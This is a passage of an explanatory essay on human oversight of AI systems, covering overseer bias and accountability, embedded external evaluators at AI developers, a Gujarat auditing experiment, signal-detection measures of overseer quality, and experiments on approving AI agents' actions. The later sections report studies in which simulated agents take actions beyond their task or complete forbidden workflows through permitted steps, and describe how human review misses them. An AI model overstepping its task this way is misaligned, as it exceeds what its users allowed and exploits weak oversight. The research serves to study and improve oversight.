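Even so, the advice changed whom participants chose. Participants without software tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair software, the preference for women disappeared, but the nationality bias didn't shrink. With the generic software, participants favoured men and discriminated against Italians. People can evidently pass on some of a system's bias even when they ignore most of its recommendations.

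Participants overrode the fair software partly to suit their own preferences. Germans, for example, preferred German applicants, and Italians preferred Italians. Such preferences had no more influence with software than without it, although Gaudeul and colleagues had worried that people might use a fair system as a neutral baseline from which to discriminate more precisely.

Money doesn't explain the results very well. Participants in the hiring version earned more if an applicant they chose did more sums, and they earned nothing for being fair. Most would have earned more by always following the software, whichever version they had. They had the same financial reason to accept discriminatory advice as fair advice, and mostly didn't take either.

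### The company comes first

The researchers then held interviews and small workshops with 13 of the participants, who had volunteered. These professionals distinguished between their own biases, their organisation's and society's. They saw their role as representing their employer's perspective and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the company first.

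Thirteen volunteers can't show how common this attitude is, and what people say they would do is weaker evidence than what they do. The experiment found that overseers didn't prevent discrimination, but it didn't test how they choose between principals, because no employer in it asked for speed and no regulator asked for fairness.

The interviews are also somewhat encouraging, because if overseers do what their company wants, a company that really wants fair decisions has a good chance of getting them. The professionals asked for more guidance on when to override the software, and complained that they never found out whether their decisions, or the software's, had been right. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend clear guidelines on overriding and regular checks of the overrides for bias. The recruiter would benefit from both, provided her manager didn't treat every override as a delay.

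### Accountable for what?

An employer can also influence an overseer by deciding what she has to answer for. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), using a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes made mistakes. Participants could miss a problem because the aid didn't report it, or follow the aid's advice when better information contradicted it. They made fewer of these errors when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

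Accountability seems to help when it covers what matters. A recruiter who has to explain only how long each vacancy took has a reason to accept the ranking quickly. If she also had to justify ten randomly chosen rejections a month, she would have a reason to read applications. The loyalties of whoever reviews her justifications would matter too. Her manager might accept "the software ranked him 34th" as sufficient justification, but a discrimination lawyer probably wouldn't.

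It is unclear how well the result carries over. In a simulator, the researchers know the correct response, but nobody knows for certain who the best 20 applicants are. An earlier experiment with professional pilots, by some of the same researchers, was also less encouraging, because telling the pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who *felt* accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

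### Blame without control

It is unfair to hold overseers accountable for harm they couldn't have prevented, which is the complaint behind Elish's term "moral crumple zone". Ben Green goes further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people generally can't do what oversight policies expect of them, so these policies make doubtful software look safe and help agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review.

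The recruiter could easily end up in this position. Suppose her manager cuts her time from four hours to 30 minutes, which is enough to read five applications. She still has the authority to change the shortlist. If a rejected woman sues, the company can say that a trained person approved every decision, and the developer can say that its software only made recommendations.

One reply is that overseers often have control, as the operator of Uber's test car did. Overseers would also have less reason to pay attention if their employer never blamed them. The Joint Research Centre's participants had control too, and some overrode fair advice to favour people like themselves. It would be odd to excuse them just because a machine was involved.

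Another reply is that Green's alternative also depends on people. The officials who review an agency's evidence have superiors and budgets, and may be under pressure to approve software the agency has already bought. But they would at least decide before the software affected anyone, and would have more than six minutes per case.

Green's argument seems more convincing as an objection to buying bad software and adding an overseer than as an objection to overseers. The experiment supports that narrower objection, since the professionals didn't neutralise the discriminatory advice. Dividing the blame according to what each party could have changed makes most sense. The manager should answer for the 30-minute limit, the developer for any fault it knew about and didn't disclose, and the recruiter for what she could have noticed in the time she had.

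### Evaluators inside AI developers

An outside evaluator can face these pressures too. It doesn't work for the company it examines, but somebody has to choose it, pay it and give it access.

Two developers promised in September 2026 to admit independent evaluators, after AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the pledge on 12 September, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised evaluators "employee-like access".

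In October, Anthropic announced the terms of its arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Six METR employees received company hardware, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can demand redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can object to these in public without revealing what they cover.

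Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Accenture, a consulting firm, is working through its AI business, Faculty, and Anthropic pays it directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic have also run a joint business group since a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess.

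According to Clubic, Anthropic wants its evaluators to be financially independent of it. A firm as large as Accenture could probably survive losing one evaluation contract, perhaps more easily than a small nonprofit could survive losing its main funder. Accenture's joint business with Anthropic is a bigger worry, because a harsh report could cost Accenture much more than the evaluation fee.

METR avoids the problem of fees by taking no compensation for its evaluations, though developers have given it free access to their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. It still depends on developers to keep granting that access, but so far this hasn't made it noticeably timid. A November report on how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research alarmed people in the field and led some to call for regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry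 it won't be enough* (2026).

OpenAI's terms are stricter. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. In many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessor's team and chooses which staff they can talk to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Apollo's agreement lets OpenAI withhold information for technical, security or commercial reasons. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. A safety researcher told NPR that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

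OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is probably fair to both sides. He welcomes the choice of assessors, whom OpenAI admitted voluntarily, but says the programme doesn't meet Altman's promise.

The difference between the two companies matters because an evaluator often learns where to look from a developer's employees. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Even if a developer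 can't dismiss an evaluator's staff, it can dismiss its own, and its remaining employees may then be unwilling to talk to the evaluator.

Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that it includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI presents its four assessments as part of keeping that pledge. The accord does not assign the choice of auditor to an outside body.

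| | Who chooses | Who pays | Who can end it | Who gets the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR takes no payment | Presumably either side | Anthropic and the public, with narrow redactions |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Presumably either side | Anthropic; publication rights are more limited than METR's |
| OpenAI's assessors | OpenAI, often down to individual staff | METR takes no payment; no common rule for the others | OpenAI, at the latest by not renewing a pilot | OpenAI, then the public after a period for fixing problems |
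| Auditors under the accord | The company | Unsettled | Presumably the company | Unsettled |

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the principles that OpenAI published in September, one of which is a period for fixing problems. Such a period is reasonable for a security hole that criminals could use. It is harder to justify for a finding that the company's safety tests are poor, because that finding doesn't become more dangerous when the public reads it.

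Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that financial regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiner. The examiner's only principal is the regulator, and the bank can't replace her with someone more agreeable.

### What happened when auditors got a new paymaster

Economists have tested how much this matters, but in textile factories rather than AI companies. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to have an annual environmental audit. The plant hired and paid the auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution in the air and waste water, and sent a report to both the plant and the state regulator.

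The system's safeguards limited an audit firm to three years in a row at the same plant and let the regulator ban auditors who filed false reports. But plants told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), less than the cost of taking the samples, so some auditors were evidently making up the numbers.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator at 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

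- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees per audit. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 on average.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

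Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or 80%, to about 6%. Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of action by the regulator.

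In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the researchers found the same improvement when they compared each firm with itself. A firm would report honestly on a plant that a third party had assigned to it but distort the figures for a plant that had hired it. The improvement was therefore not simply a result of using more honest auditors.

The incentives explain why. Under the old system, an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a client worth about 24,000 rupees a year. In the second year of the experiment, the plant couldn't dismiss him, and inaccurate readings could cost him up to 17,500 rupees per audit. Higher pay alone probably wouldn't have been enough. The researchers estimate that doing the work properly raised an auditor's costs by about 26,000 rupees, while the new system raised his average fee by only 21,000. Without the repeat measurements,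 he could have kept the higher fee and continued to make up readings.

Gujarat's regulator adopted part of the reform in 2015 by issuing guidelines that require random assignment, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

### From factories to AI developers

The researchers introduced all four changes together, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. They found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped separately. They caution that the result may not apply to other sectors.

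A second engineer can measure the same chimney ten days later and expect a similar answer, but evaluators of AI have no such agreed measurement. One researcher interviewed by NPR described the evaluation of complex systems as "a mess". A bonus for accuracy makes little sense if nobody knows the accurate answer, although a second team could repeat some narrower tests, such as checking whether a developer's monitoring catches a fault that the testers planted.

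Random assignment would also be harder for AI, because only a handful of groups can evaluate the most advanced models, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Developers worry, too, that an evaluator who moves between rivals could leak their secrets, which is partly why Anthropic keeps the design of its models from METR.

The evaluators are probably more honest than Gujarat's auditors were. Most are nonprofits, and no one has accused them of inventing results. Their bias is more likely to come from what they are allowed to examine. Gujarat's rules fixed the format of the report, so a plant couldn't ask its auditor to leave out the waste water. OpenAI, by contrast, negotiates the scope of each assessment separately. An evaluator could report truthfully on everything it saw and still miss the worst problem because it was in a system the evaluator wasn't allowed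 to examine.

The central fund is the part of the experiment that would transfer most easily. Developers could pay into it, and someone else could choose the evaluators and set the questions. METR already refuses payment, but the developer still decides whether to invite it.

Illinois will require audits of AI developers from 2028 under SB 315, a law that Anthropic supported, according to The Decoder. The law will test whether making audits compulsory helps. Gujarat's audits were also compulsory, but nearly a third of them were false while the plants chose and paid the auditors. Duflo and colleagues describe this arrangement as the usual one in third-party auditing, so Illinois will have the same conflict of interest unless its rules require someone other than the developer to choose and pay the auditor.

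The effect of a report also depends on what its recipient can do with it. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or have its electricity cut off, and it used its harshest penalties on plants far above the pollution limit. Amodei now wants a government agency with comparable powers over AI, which could block or withdraw a model that fails mandatory tests by qualified outsiders. Under the voluntary arrangements of 2026, an evaluator that finds something alarming can tell the developer and, as far as its agreement allows, the public, but neither METR nor any other evaluator can stop a release.

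## How is the quality of human oversight measured?

In Gujarat, engineers could check an auditor by measuring the same chimney again. To check an overseer, an employer similarly needs a reliable way to know which of the AI system's outputs were faulty. It could then count how many faulty outputs she stopped and how many sound ones she stopped by mistake. Few employers know which outputs were faulty, so they tend to count what their software already records, such as how often she overrules the system.

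Psychologists have better measures, which they have used to study people who search for rare and dangerous things, such as airport screeners and radiologists. Their findings about rare targets come from those jobs and from laboratory searches, so the findings may not fully apply to people who check AI. Three experiments published in 2026 measured people overseeing AI, but none varied whom the overseers worked for.

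### Hits and false alarms

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as a signal detection problem. Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well someone can tell faulty outputs from sound ones (sensitivity) and how readily she reports a fault when she suspects one (response bias). A simple error count mixes the two together.

Stopping a faulty output counts as a hit for the overseer, and letting one through counts as a miss. Stopping a sound output is a false alarm, and letting one through is a correct rejection. The last name is slightly confusing, because the overseer is rejecting the idea that something is wrong.

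Suppose that 20 of 1,000 outputs are faulty, and that an overseer stops 15 of these and 49 sound ones. Her hit rate *H* is 15/20, or 0.75, and her false-alarm rate *F* is 49/980, or 0.05. Her sensitivity is

d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

Here z converts a rate to a normal score, the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area below it. Since z(0.75) is 0.67 and z(0.05) is −1.64, d′ is about 2.3.

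The theory assumes that each output looks more or less suspicious to her, and that faulty ones look more suspicious on average. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is d′. If it is zero, she can't tell faulty outputs from sound ones at all. She stops every output that looks more suspicious than some limit, called the criterion:

c = −½[z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

Hers is about 0.5. At zero, the limit would be halfway between the two averages, so a positive value means she lets through some outputs that look more like a typical faulty output than a typical sound one.

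### Speed and vague rules

Now suppose her manager complains about the queue, which grows with every output she stops. She can still tell faulty outputs from sound ones as well as before, but she stops only the obviously faulty ones. If her false-alarm rate falls to 0.01 and d′ stays the same, she will stop about ten of the 20 faulty outputs, and c will rise to about 1.2.

Another overseer has plenty of time, but nobody has told her what counts as a fault. She stops 12 faulty outputs and 147 sound ones, so d′ falls to about 1.3.

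| | First overseer | Pressed for speed | Unsure what counts as a fault | Approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs stopped, of 20 | 15 | 10 | 12 | 0 |
| Sound outputs stopped, of 980 | 49 | 10 | 147 | 0 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.3 | – |
| Criterion (c) | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.4 | – |
| Share of outputs stopped | 6.4% | 2.0% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Share of correct decisions | 94.6% | 98.0% | 84.5% | 98.0% |

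An overseer who approves everything is right 98% of the time, so an employer that rewarded accuracy would prefer her to the first overseer, who catches three-quarters of the faults.

The numbers in the example were invented to illustrate a hypothesis that conflicting aims move the criterion and unclear aims reduce sensitivity. The hypothesis could easily be wrong. A hurried overseer may read less of each output, which would lower her sensitivity too, and one who doesn't know the rule may approve whatever she is unsure about, which would shift her criterion. Researchers could test the hypothesis by randomly giving overseers either a clear or a vague definition of a fault, giving half of each group a demand for speed that conflicts with careful checking, and comparing d′ and c across the four groups.

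Researchers already use instructions to try to change people's criterion, which is how much evidence they need before reporting a threat. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, 31 certified airport screeners inspected images under two instructions, one to decide as they normally would and one to decide more liberally, on less evidence. The study compared d′ with three other measures of detection. A good measure of sensitivity should stay about the same when only the instruction changes.

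The formula for d′ also assumes that suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for faulty and sound outputs, which may not be true. It gives no finite value when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, which is why the table has gaps. Twenty faults are too few for a precise estimate. An overseer who catches 15 of them could have a true hit rate from about 50% to 90%.

### Choosing the standard

Evaluators must define a fault before they can count an overseer's hits. Langer and colleagues point out that this is straightforward for inaccurate outputs but that detecting unfairness requires choosing a standard. For example, the recruiter's software put 15 men and five women in the top 20. She misses a fault by approving that list if fairness means equal numbers of men and women, but she may be right to approve it if fairness means choosing the best-qualified people. Her measured sensitivity could therefore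 change with the standard, even if she noticed the same things.

Somebody also has to decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The first overseer in the example misses five faults and stops 49 sound outputs, while the hurried one misses ten and stops ten. The first does better overall if a miss is more than about eight times as bad as a false alarm (39 extra false alarms divided by five extra hits). *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* explains that in a pharmacy, a false alarm may be a minor disruption, whereas a miss could give a patient the wrong pill. A pharmacy owner who sees only the disruption may prefer the hurried overseer. The formula for c describes where an overseer draws the line, but it can't determine whether the owner or the patient should choose it.

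### Overrides, minutes and agreement

An overseer's override rate, the share of outputs she stops, is easy to record but hard to interpret. A person who stopped 64 outputs at random would have the same rate as the first overseer but catch only one or two faults. The right rate also depends on how many outputs are faulty. If 100 of the 1,000 outputs were faulty, the first overseer would stop 120 of them at the same hit and false-alarm rates. Her overrides would less than double while the faults increased fivefold, so a manager who watched only overrides would underestimate the problem. The approval rate has the same weakness, because it is 100% minus the override rate.

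A very short review time can rule out careful work, since nobody can properly read a six-page application in ten seconds. But a long review may be due to careful thought, a badly designed screen or a telephone call.

Two overseers could agree on everything by approving everything, and measures such as kappa don't reveal whether they share the same blind spot. Their disagreements are more useful. Suppose two overseers independently check the same outputs, and an expert then confirms which of the ones they stopped were faulty. One found 15 faults, the other found 12, and nine appear on both lists. The second overseer caught nine of the first one's 15, or 60%. If she catches 60% of all faults, her 12 imply a total of 20:

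estimated faults = (15 × 12) / 9 = 20

Together they found 18 faults, so they missed about two. The method underestimates the total if both tend to overlook the same kind of fault.

### Planted errors

An employer can also insert known faults and count how many the overseer stops. Airports have done this for years. Many countries require Threat Image Projection, which adds a fictitious gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a traveller's bag (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*). A screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test. If her monthly results fall below a set standard, she must take remedial training.

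Planted errors work like the gold items in labelling, except that they can change how people search. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among similar shapes. In the ordinary task, 10% of 250 pictures contained a T, and the students received no feedback. In another version, they also saw 50 practice pictures with feedback, either in one batch or scattered through the task. Both arrangements improved detection of the T in the ordinary pictures, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Students also took about 8% longer to decide there was no T.

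The improvement depended on which letters the researchers planted. When students had to look for both a T and an O, they improved more at finding whichever letter was planted more often. Eye tracking suggested that the planted letters drew their attention towards similar features without making them inspect more of the picture. This is a serious limitation for oversight of AI, because if a hospital plants last year's faults, an overseer may get better at finding those without getting better at noticing new ones.

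Planted errors also make faults more common. If an employer adds 100 planted errors to the 1,000 outputs, the share of faulty ones rises from 2% to 11%. The overseer will probably be more alert than usual, so she may do better in an annual test than during the rest of the year. Continuous planting avoids this, but it adds work, may annoy people, and doesn't always work better than the alternatives. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases gave no better sensitivity than having two people screen each image.

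As with gold items, the score also depends on who wrote the planted errors.

### Why people miss rare faults

People miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Professionals are affected too. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners.

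According to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, most earlier studies attribute missed rare targets to a change in the criterion, with little loss of sensitivity. People who rarely see a target demand more evidence before they report one, and they give up searching sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes the same pattern for baggage, where people looking for rare targets have fewer hits and fewer false alarms, and look at fewer objects in each bag. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tracked the attention of 60 people during a search and attribute the misses mainly to mind wandering instead.

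This makes the hypothesis about conflicting aims harder to test. Reviewers may set a high criterion because their manager wants speed or because the system rarely makes mistakes. To tell these causes apart, a researcher would have to keep the share of faulty outputs the same in every group.

Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people became more reluctant to report targets when targets were rare, if they learned after each case whether they had been right. Without feedback, this reluctance often weakened or disappeared, and in some sorting tasks people instead began to count more things as targets once real ones became scarce. Overseers often get little feedback, and the personnel and banking professionals in the European Commission's experiment complained about this. An overseer of a reliable system might therefore start to object to trivial things, and her employer could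 mistake this for vigilance.

Most attempts to help people detect rare targets have had little success. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists several that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slowing responses and having two searchers work together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and in that study false alarms rose too. Rewards may help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal, but that rarity had a stronger effect than reward when the two conflicted. A bonus for finding faults may therefore only partly offset their rarity.

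### Are the two better together?

The overseer and the AI system can also be measured as a team. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways in which oversight can be effective. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails. In error detection, the person spots inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the two together do better than either would alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examines whether synergy occurs by reviewing experiments on people working with AI.

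An overseer can pass one of these tests and fail another. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 physicians, 38% of them final-year students, classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. They told the physicians that the system had been 96% accurate in tests, but its actual accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally zero.

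The physicians' accuracy fell with it, from 81% to 58%. Half of them had to classify each recording before they saw the advice, which also measured their unaided accuracy. This didn't decline, and after the first ten recordings it was higher than their accuracy with the AI.

Schlicker and colleagues propose two alternative standards for success. Under the first, the physician and the AI together should do better than the AI alone. Under the second, they should do no worse than the physician alone. In the first ten recordings, physicians working with the AI failed the first standard, because a physician who accepted all the AI's advice would have been right 90% of the time. In the last ten, they easily passed the first standard because the AI was always wrong, but they failed the second. A hospital that used only the first standard would rate its physicians most highly when the AI's advice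 was least accurate.

Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's advice didn't help physicians. In the last ten recordings, those who did so were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. Some who committed first must have changed correct answers to wrong ones, because the AI was never right. Their confidence in their own judgement also fell faster than their trust in the AI.

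Only six of the 48 physicians mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked directly about changes. But the researchers had presented the AI as support for the physicians' own classifications, and using it that way is a different job from monitoring it for failure. The researchers suggest testing training that clearly specifies the oversight role. The decline in reliability was also unusually fast and severe, and in the last ten recordings the sound didn't match the picture on the screen, so the experiment is a poor guide to how physicians would respond to a small, gradual fault.

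### Approving what AI agents do

AI agents, which send emails, move files and spend money on someone's behalf, often stop to ask a person for approval. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested what that person needs to see. In their main example, a user wants an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent builds a file from the raw invoices and asks for permission to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks harmless, so the request seems fine unless the reviewer knows what is in the file and what the user said.

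The researchers assigned 80 volunteers to four versions of the approval screen, 20 to each. Each volunteer reviewed 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The last two columns below are approximate figures derived from each group's percentages.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 1.3 | 0.8 |
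| Also the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Also the user's instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 1.8 | 0.2 |

With more information, reviewers got better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones, but they also became more likely to refuse requests in general. A company that recorded only the drop in unsafe approvals couldn't have distinguished between these two changes. The reviewers who spent the longest weren't the best, so time would have been a poor measure here as well.

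The third version is the closest any of these experiments comes to varying role clarity, because it added the user's instruction to the screen. It also added the log of earlier steps, so the instruction may explain only part of any improvement. The difference between the last two versions could be due to chance. Hossain and colleagues estimate it at 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, with a plausible range from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 more. They call their analysis exploratory and didn't register it in advance.

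*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a larger experiment, with 113 people in the analysis, none of whom worked in software. They supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. The task required 11 of these, and the other seven, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass, went beyond it.

- People who decided on every action approved 96 of 238 that went too far (40%) and let through 94.1% of the required ones. They spent about eight seconds on each action.
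- In a second group, an AI model approved eight actions by itself and referred ten to the person, including all seven that went too far. People approved 46% of those seven.
- A third group wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money. For 81% of the rules they chose "ask me", and when the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the actions that went too far. A few others ran automatically, so 60% went ahead in total.

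Seven of every ten requests the second group saw went beyond the task, so rarity can't explain that group's approvals. The third group's higher approval rate may be partly due to who was in it, because Yan assigned people to the groups at random at first but later added participants only to the group that wrote rules. People in all three groups said they felt in control, so an overseer's own sense of control is another poor measure.

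Many of these approvals may not have been mistakes, though. In the first group, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome. The group's approval rate falls to 32% if that action is excluded. Participants were supervising their own assistant, so approving an extra action could mean they had changed their minds about what they wanted from it. An employee approving an extra action on a customer's behalf doesn't have that freedom, so the same approval would be a mistake.

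Both experiments were also short, with sessions of about 11 and 20 minutes. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said that how closely they monitor an agent depends on the risk, their trust in it, the time they have and how tired they are. Results from fresh volunteers may therefore be a poor guide to how well someone oversees an agent on a Friday afternoon, after approving 300 actions that caused no trouble.

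### Harm avoided

Oversight is usually meant to prevent harm, so it seems natural to measure how much harm it prevents. The EDPS (2025), the European Union's data protection supervisor, calls oversight effective if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for example by preventing harm or promoting fairness. By this standard, an overseer who stops ten trivial faults but misses one fatal one has done badly, even though her hit rate is 91%.

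An overseer's effect is hard to measure because nobody can observe what would have happened without her. Suppose a diagnostic system working alone would seriously harm one patient in 100,000, and a hospital uses it 10,000 times a year. The hospital should expect one such harm every ten years without an overseer and one every 20 years with an overseer who prevents half of them. Five years without a serious harm would be unsurprising in either case. Similarly, Uber's test cars had driven for some time with distracted operators before one of the cars killed someone.

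Pooling records from many hospitals and counting lesser harms that occur more often would both help. For low-risk decisions, but not for brain scans, an employer could let a random share of outputs through unreviewed and compare their outcomes with those of reviewed outputs.

### Whose miss was it?

None of these measures shows whether an overseer missed a problem because she was careless, lacked the information or thought it was someone else's responsibility. Gaube and colleagues identify three conditions for successful monitoring that help to find the cause: the relevant information has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. If any of these conditions isn't met, d′ falls, but the size of the fall doesn't show which one.

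An overseer can also meet all three conditions and still do nothing. Suppose the first overseer noticed two of the five faults she let through, but assumed the technician was dealing with them. She would have detected 17 of the 20 faults but stopped only 15. Her d′ would be 2.7 based on the faults she noticed, compared with 2.3 based on those she stopped.

People may also choose different things to check, as participants did in the grading workshops that Faas and colleagues ran. If an examiner counted only unjustly awarded points as faults, participants who had concentrated on borderline cases would seem less sensitive, even if they did what they believed the job required.

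An employer can separate these explanations only if it records the overseer's responsibilities along with her results. For each output in a test, it would need to know who had to decide, what definition of a fault and how much time she had, and whether she was allowed to stop the system. It should also ask what she noticed and whom she told, and record this separately from what she did. Where two principals gave her instructions, it should keep both sets and score her decisions against each, because an overseer who looks careless by the regulator's standard may have followed her manager's almost perfectly.

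Regulators have to choose how thoroughly human oversight must be tested. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe a choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and tests with real overseers, which take a lot of resources in every setting where people oversee AI. A checklist can show that a hospital has named an overseer and given her authority to stop the system, and a test with planted errors can show how many of them she stops. But if the hospital keeps the two records separately, it can't tell from either one why she let an error through.
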